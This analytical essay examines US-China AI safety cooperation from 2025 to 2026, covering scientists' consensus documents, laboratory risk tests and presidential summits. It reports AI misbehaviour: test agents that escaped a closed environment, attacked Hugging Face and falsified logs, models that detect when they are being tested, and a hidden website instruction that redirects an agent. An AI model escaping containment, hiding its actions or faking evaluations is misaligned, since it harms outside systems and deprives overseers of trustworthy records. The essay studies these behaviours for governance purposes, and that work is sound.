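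The choice of participants is a more serious problem. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to pick people who would engage constructively, for example because they were keen to improve AI safety. The Singapore contributors were not a random sample, and many had made careers in AI safety, so their agreement cannot show what most AI researchers in either country think. Xiao (2026), who writes from Tsinghua, reports in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that many Chinese and American experts have similar concerns whatever their politics, but these were people Xiao had met through the same kind of dialogue.

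The meeting showed that both countries had respected scientists who were willing to work on a common text. This matters for joint research, which depends more on willing partners than on majority support. A survey of randomly chosen researchers in both countries would be a better test of general opinion than the meeting was.

The contributors may also have meant different things by "safety". Chatham House observes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. It doubts that states will ever fully agree on a definition, and even the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union set different levels of risk. The Singapore drafters reduced the problem by describing technical tasks, such as measuring a model's abilities or switching the model off, which are useful under several definitions.

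The difference returns when someone has to decide what counts as a failure, such as which answers a chatbot should refuse to give. In February 2026, Teo said that countries largely agreed on principles such as transparency and safety but still had to put them into practice. She called for standard evaluation methods that would work under different national rules. The Singapore agreement could help researchers develop such methods, but it did not settle which results should keep a product off the market.

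The list of contributors included no large Chinese AI companies or American federal officials, which may have made agreement easier. Including the companies would not necessarily have prevented it, since the heads of two Chinese AI companies had signed the Beijing red lines. But IAPS knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from the leaders of Chinese companies than from American ones. That had begun to change by 2026, when the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai were publicly discussing very advanced AI and the need to evaluate its safety, according to CISS. Neither the signatures nor these discussions show that the large Chinese companies would have accepted the Singapore text.

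On 28 May 2025, soon after the Consensus was published, technical experts presented its three research areas to ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations at a closed meeting in Singapore. Teo (2025), in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, wrote that the ministers and officials acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future conversations. She recorded no commitment to pay for any of the research and did not say whether the United States or China attended.

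## From research priorities to government talks, May 2025 to December 2026

Ministers and officials heard about the Singapore Consensus in May 2025 but promised no money for it, and within two months rival plans for governing AI had come out in Washington and Shanghai. Chinese and American scientists kept meeting, and in 2026 their governments began to talk about AI again. By the autumn, the governments urgently needed to discuss AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems.

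### Washington and Shanghai in July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. One of its stated aims was to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies", where the administration wanted American diplomats to argue for light rules that reflected American values. But the plan also proposed more research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, both of which were on the Singapore list.

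That same week, from 22 to 25 July, IDAIS held its fourth meeting, in Shanghai. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who had all signed earlier statements, signed the new one, the Shanghai Consensus. Concordia AI also lists newer signatories, including Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

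The earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger, but in Shanghai the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for developers to give assurances that their systems were safe, and for more research on AI that is safe by design. They also asked for verifiable global red lines on behaviour. The five red lines from Beijing had been hard to verify because they relied on terms, such as "unduly", that nobody could measure.

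The World AI Conference opened in the same city on 26 July. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan contained 13 proposals, and those on safety went further than the general call for shared tests and warnings. Countries would recognise each other's safety tests, so developers would not have to repeat them in every market. Open-source developers would get technical safety guidelines and a system for checking compliance. The plan favoured the United Nations as the centre of AI governance, nearly the opposite of what Washington had proposed three days earlier.

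Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the opening ceremony. Official media said it would probably be based in Shanghai and would work on innovation, governance and access for poorer countries, but gave no timetable. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, invited other countries to help design it.

An American official could read these proposals as a real offer, since several overlap with what the Singapore contributors thought rivals could share, or as the kind of influence the American plan was meant to counter. Concordia AI noted that the action plan came from the conference, not directly from China's central government.

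The scientists also met Chinese officials that week. Before the conference, Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, met Hinton, Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft adviser Craig Mundie. Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. The official accounts of the two meetings do not describe in any detail which dangers they discussed.

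A less prominent workshop, on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, was closer to what the governments did next. Concordia AI held it with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford research groups and two Tsinghua institutes. People from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations attended on condition that nobody would be quoted by name. Fourteen months later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

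### What the Shanghai laboratory's tests found

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director had proposed yellow and red lines a year earlier, now had test results to go with them. Its researchers examined 18 leading models, from Chinese and American developers, for seven kinds of risk:

- helping with cyberattacks
- helping with biological or chemical weapons
- persuading and manipulating people
- doing AI research without adequate control
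- deceiving or scheming against their operators
- copying themselves
- colluding with other AI systems

For each kind, a yellow line marks an early warning and a red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where routine release and monitoring are enough. If a model is between the two lines, its developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict its use. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

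The researchers reported that no model had crossed a red line, and that none had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were in the yellow zone. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons, and they wanted more detailed studies before saying more.

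That last result shows only that the team could not rule out the danger, not that the danger exists. The first Singapore Consensus had already warned that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability. The results also went out of date quickly. By mid-2026, several developers said their own tests no longer ruled out a "high" risk of cyberattacks or biological misuse, according to the second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

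The tests are still important for cooperation because they cover much the same dangers that American laboratories test for. American officials had left Geneva in 2024 with the impression that their Chinese counterparts considered such risks theoretical. State-backed Chinese researchers were now measuring these risks and publishing work that Americans could check. Interest had also spread beyond the laboratory. At the Shanghai conference, Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Yu heads CAICT, the government think tank behind the company safety commitments.

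### The second Singapore meeting

Scientists met again in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 to revise the Consensus, and the organisers published the result in July. The table compares the two versions.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Planning committee | 8 members, 2 from Chinese institutions | 14 members, 5 from Chinese institutions |
| Writing coordinators | 5, none from a Chinese institution | 7, 2 from a Chinese institution |
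| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| US federal bodies | None | None |
| Areas of research | 3 | 4 |

All eight original planners stayed. The new ones included Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a US-dominated association of leading AI companies, also joined. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, worked for Concordia AI. In 2025, Chinese institutions had probably influenced the choice of topics more than the wording, but a year later their staff were also helping with the writing.

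At least 20 people on the new list worked for Chinese institutions, up from 15. They included one employee each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI, a smaller company whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines. Their inclusion partly fills the largest gap in the first agreement. For example, the Alibaba employee could object if a proposal would not work for a company that releases the weights of its main models, as Alibaba does. Huawei had been on the American Entity List for seven years, but the exemption for published research presumably covered its employee, as it had covered the contributor from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

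The listed contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which make some of China's most capable models. As in 2025, an employee's contribution does not bind the company.

The list of contributors includes no US government body either, although it does include the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office and India's technology ministry. The contributor with the closest link to the US government was Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who had been chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute under Biden. CAICT, which advises Chinese officials, had two people on the list and could pass on to those officials what the contributors learned in Singapore. The American contributors would have had to brief their government informally.

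### Misuse, open weights and evasive models

The new version of the Consensus has a fourth area of research, societal resilience, which covers ways to prepare society for failures and attacks that aren't prevented. Some of this work was part of "control" in 2025. Bengio and colleagues separated it because misuse incidents had increased so much that prevention was clearly not enough. They cite cyberattacks and sexual images made of people without their consent. They also report that new models had raised the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

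Resilience research covers monitoring AI across society and responding when something goes wrong. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders so that someone with an AI-written plan for a pathogen would still find it hard to get the material. Software makers could distribute fixes faster. Rivals can share much of this research fairly easily, because a faster way to fix hospital software does not make anyone's AI more powerful.

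The contributors gave special attention to models whose weights anyone can download. They estimate that these models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In a hypothetical example, an American company builds a closed model that can find serious flaws in bank software, and it blocks dangerous requests. Banks would have three to 12 months to repair their software before open-weight models matched that ability and anyone could remove their safeguards.

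Removing dangerous material from the original training data is currently the hardest safeguard to undo after release. The contributors also want developers to test a model before release by deliberately retraining it to do harm, because an attacker would do the same. Both measures would cost developers money and would heavily burden Chinese companies. Employees of several Chinese companies nevertheless worked on the text, though it is unclear whether anyone tried to soften it.

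Measurement had become harder since 2025 because some models could detect when they were being tested. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found that its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of the model's behaviour elsewhere, because its outputs so often mentioned that it was probably being tested. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, including Pan Xudong, who contributed to the Consensus, have studied the same effect under the name "evaluation faking". Neither country has an obvious advantage on this problem, and solving it would help both trust their own tests.

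Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may no longer understand how the supervision works. The contributors want ways to check the AI supervisors, and they want outside authorities to be able to see how far a company has automated its own AI research.

The first Consensus did not rank its research topics. The second partly ranks them, with a guide that sorts the research into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control, and identifies the most urgent work in each. A funder interested in child safety can learn from it that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. The guide does not help funders choose between areas, such as child safety and loss of control.

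Bengio and colleagues were also more direct about politics. They noted that leaders of the main AI powers would meet during 2026, and wrote that it was in those leaders' interest to agree to share information and collaborate on research. They listed shared incident reporting among the few subjects that mattered in every policy area. However, the document is still an agenda and does not require anyone to run joint experiments.

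### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report covers AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It draws ten principles from rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union and from the practices of leading developers. The table applies each principle to an invented agent that books travel for a company's staff.

| Stage | Principle | What it could mean for the travel agent |
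|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | It can use booking sites and one payment card, but not the company's email. |
| Design | Traceable identity | An airline can see which agent it is dealing with and whom the agent works for. |
| Design | Auditability | Staff can go through a record of everything the agent did. |
| Testing | Validated deployment | The company tries it on dummy bookings before giving it real money. |
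| Testing | Adversarial resilience | It ignores a hidden instruction on a hotel's website to send the card number elsewhere. |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | It does not get into a bidding war with another company's agent. |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Monitoring software catches a forbidden purchase while the agent is making it. |
| Operation | Interruptibility | An employee can stop it without leaving a trip half paid for. |
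| Operation | Legibility | It shows its reasons in a form that staff can follow. |
| Operation | Human oversight | A manager approves anything above a certain price. |

Engineers already know how to apply some of these. Limiting what a program can reach is an old idea in computer security, and companies can use tools that work across different systems. Researchers know much less about how large groups of agents behave together. Responsibility is also divided, because one company may build the model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may rent out the computers it runs on.

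The principles are good candidates for cooperation between rivals. They mostly organise existing knowledge, so they resemble the "protocols" that Bucknall and colleagues had rated as low-risk. Companies in both countries are also selling agents that customers do not yet fully trust. Two months after the meeting, an attack by a group of agents in an American test showed how much the less developed principles mattered.

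### The Beijing summit and "AI safety in parallel"

President Trump was in Beijing on 15 May 2026, three days before the scientists met in Singapore. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, the first since the 2024 Geneva meeting.

In July, Sheehan suggested how such a dialogue might work, in an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it considered this necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. The most important decisions would be domestic. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, since he thinks one with real force is probably impossible for now.

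Sheehan sees two uses for talks, even if each side acts for its own reasons. Talks can make systems in both countries safer, as when one side warns the other of a new threat or describes how to test for it. They can also let each side know what precautions the other is taking. Officials could handle the sensitive subjects and leave the rest to unofficial dialogues.

He also thinks Americans can learn from China about regulation, a point few of the other proposals mention. Chinese regulators require companies to register and test their models, and they have written rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots. He believes these requirements did not dramatically slow innovation. He would not copy the system, because parts of it conflict with free speech, but he thinks Americans could borrow some of its technical methods.

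Sheehan would refuse if Chinese officials offered to do more on safety in return for looser chip export controls, because he doubts that a government would do difficult safety work well as a concession. This is a reasonable point about effort, but it leaves open what China gains from attending the talks. Chinese officials had wanted to discuss the export controls at Geneva. Sheehan's answer has to be that a less dangerous rival and better information are enough reason for China to attend.

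Sheehan's proposal is a form of coordination, like the Singapore Consensus, but it would require slightly more of the two countries because officials would have to exchange information regularly. He admits that it may not be enough if the technology develops quickly.

### The summer's incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cyber abilities in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was being scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent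 had also broken into a government health data portal.

Both victims were outside China, but an incident between the two countries could be worse. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, or the reverse, it's unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Part of the danger is the misunderstanding, which the two governments can reduce without agreeing on anything else about AI.

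The incidents also weakened the view that loss of control was an abstract worry. The agents did something nobody had asked them to do, outside the environment they were supposed to stay in, and tried to conceal it. In Geneva, the two sides could discuss such behaviour only as a forecast. The agents did not take over anything important, and their developer eventually contained them.

### The September summit

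Chinese and American officials held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI in September, during an eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. The ministry was evidently not counting the Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials had led. Including AI in the trade consultations gave it a regular place on an agenda both presidents cared about. It also put economic negotiators in charge, who had tariffs to discuss at the same meetings.

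Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House announced the same two results in different words. It described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, which does not yet exist, so a text about the risks of "SI" could in principle cover much less than one about the risks of AI. The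 rest of the wording is so similar that the two governments probably differed only in branding. But they will need to agree on what the term covers if officials ever have to decide whether an incident with an ordinary chatbot belongs in the channel.

The September agreement was a clear advance on the Geneva talks. Both governments announced the same two steps and a month for the next meeting, whereas in 2024 they issued separate accounts and decided nothing. But neither step amounts to joint research. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

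### What an incident channel would need

In September, the governments did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson of Brookings also spoke to VOA. Chan would limit the channel to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and she wants both leaders told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

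The attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test if the site had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's, since it did not obviously cause serious harm. A low threshold lets officials practice on minor cases, but it also requires each government to tell its rival regularly about failures at its own companies, which neither will want to do.

Triolo's most useful point is that the two governments need domestic reporting systems first, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Assume, for illustration, a 70% chance that the company notices, an 80% chance that it then tells Washington, and a 50% chance that Washington then tells Beijing. The chance that Beijing receives a warning is then 28%. Even if Washington passed on everything it heard, the chance would rise only to 56%.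 In this example, the rules for companies matter as much as the channel between the capitals.

A warning also has to be believable. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the other government might not be able to tell an honest message from a dishonest one. The sender could support its account with records of what the agent did, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly tampered with such records. Research on logs that an agent can't alter, and on identifying who an agent belongs to, would therefore make the channel more useful. Both subjects are among the principles that scientists had agreed on in Singapore. However, detailed records may also reveal how a company's systems work, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

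Chinese commentary described similar problems. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person on the Chinese negotiating side who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific matters in November. It proposes that the two sides classify AI risks and agree on which are major, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. It also calls for more countries to take part in AI governance, a familiar Chinese position.

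The proposal for consequences is surprisingly strict, since it has usually been American officials who complained that promises on AI could not be enforced. But it is a commentator's suggestion and may go beyond what the government would accept.

### Testing practices and the Shenzhen summit

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said that besides the channel for serious incidents, he wanted the two sides to use the next talks "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He also hoped they would share ways of keeping human judgement in charge.

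This was a considerable change from May 2024, when Biden's officials had ruled out technical collaboration before they reached Geneva. It was also the closest either government had come to the scientists' agenda, because evaluation is a large part of both versions of the Singapore Consensus. How sensitive an exchange would be depends on what "best practices" means. Officials could describe how they recruit volunteers for a test or report uncertainty without revealing much. Test questions about pathogens, or techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, would be far more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues had judged evaluations harder to share than protocols, and an exchange of general practices would mostly involve protocols. The American testing centre and the CnAISDA members that test models would also have to take part in some way.

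Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", and that AI should not conduct major military actions by itself. If both governments mean this, the agreement goes well beyond the Biden-Xi statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

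The evidence for the broader promise is much weaker, though, because it rests on one American official's account of a private conversation. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying much the same, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

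Nobody has explained what keeping humans in charge of military AI would require. A human would be involved if a commander approved a whole operation and left a machine to choose each target, but also if he had to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the principle but told VOA that officers under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people.

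The chip dispute continued throughout. Just before the summit, Washington tightened its controls again with rules that Bessent's and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's departments had helped to draft, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the summit nevertheless included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. As with the 2024 nuclear statement, the chip dispute did not stop the two leaders from discussing AI risks.

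The new rules could also affect safety researchers. Earlier controls had generally let people in China rent time on advanced chips in other countries, but the Commerce Department was now restricting that too. That may make large experiments of any kind harder for Chinese laboratories to run.

Officials were also due to hold their own dialogue, separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round and were preparing it within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the officials met on the planned date, who took part, or what they decided. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

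### Doubts about how far the talks can go

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favours tighter chip controls, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep racing. The United States wants to protect its lead, and China does not want to stop competing while it might still win. McGuire does see some value in talks, because they could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, VOA reported.

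Chan is more hopeful, suggesting that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two arguments are compatible if confidence helps start talks but rivalry still makes it harder to agree on limits. They also imply that a sudden Chinese advance could threaten the dialogue.

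Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home, which is essentially Sheehan's approach. So sceptics and supporters disagree less about the next meeting than about what might follow it. Both expect an exchange of information, and hardly anyone expects joint work on advanced models.

### Whether the scientists influenced officials

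The governments took up several ideas that scientists had already proposed. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS signatories wanted national authorities to collect reports of AI incidents and meet to plan for emergencies. The 2025 Singapore Consensus listed records of serious incidents among the things competitors could share, and the Shanghai workshop that July dealt with crisis coordination. Bessent's interest in testing advanced models before release also closely follows the scientists' agenda.

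But similar ideas can have other sources. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and any official worried about an accidental clash would think of one. The presidents agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot explain why the talks began. The attack is a good explanation, though, for why a channel for incidents became one of the first results, since it gave officials a concrete case they could describe without any theory of AI risk.

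The scientists had better connections in Beijing than in Washington. Xue Lan advises the State Council, CAICT's staff worked on the second Consensus, and senior officials received Hinton. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary drew on interviews with leading participants in unofficial US-China dialogues and with someone close to the Chinese negotiators, so people in Beijing were at least hearing both groups' ideas together. These connections make it plausible that the dialogues gave Chinese officials some of their vocabulary and a list of manageable subjects, but they don't show that a negotiator changed a position because of what a scientist said.

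The case is weaker in Washington. No federal agency appears on either Singapore list, and the administration had withdrawn from the *International AI Safety Report*. The Treasury led the American side of the dialogue, and its officials could have learned about testing and incidents from American companies, which dealt with both every day.

On this evidence, the scientists' agreements came before the official talks and probably made them a little easier to prepare, mainly in China. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the two governments negotiated a definition of an AI incident that used the scientists' thresholds, or staffed a channel with researchers who had worked together in Singapore.
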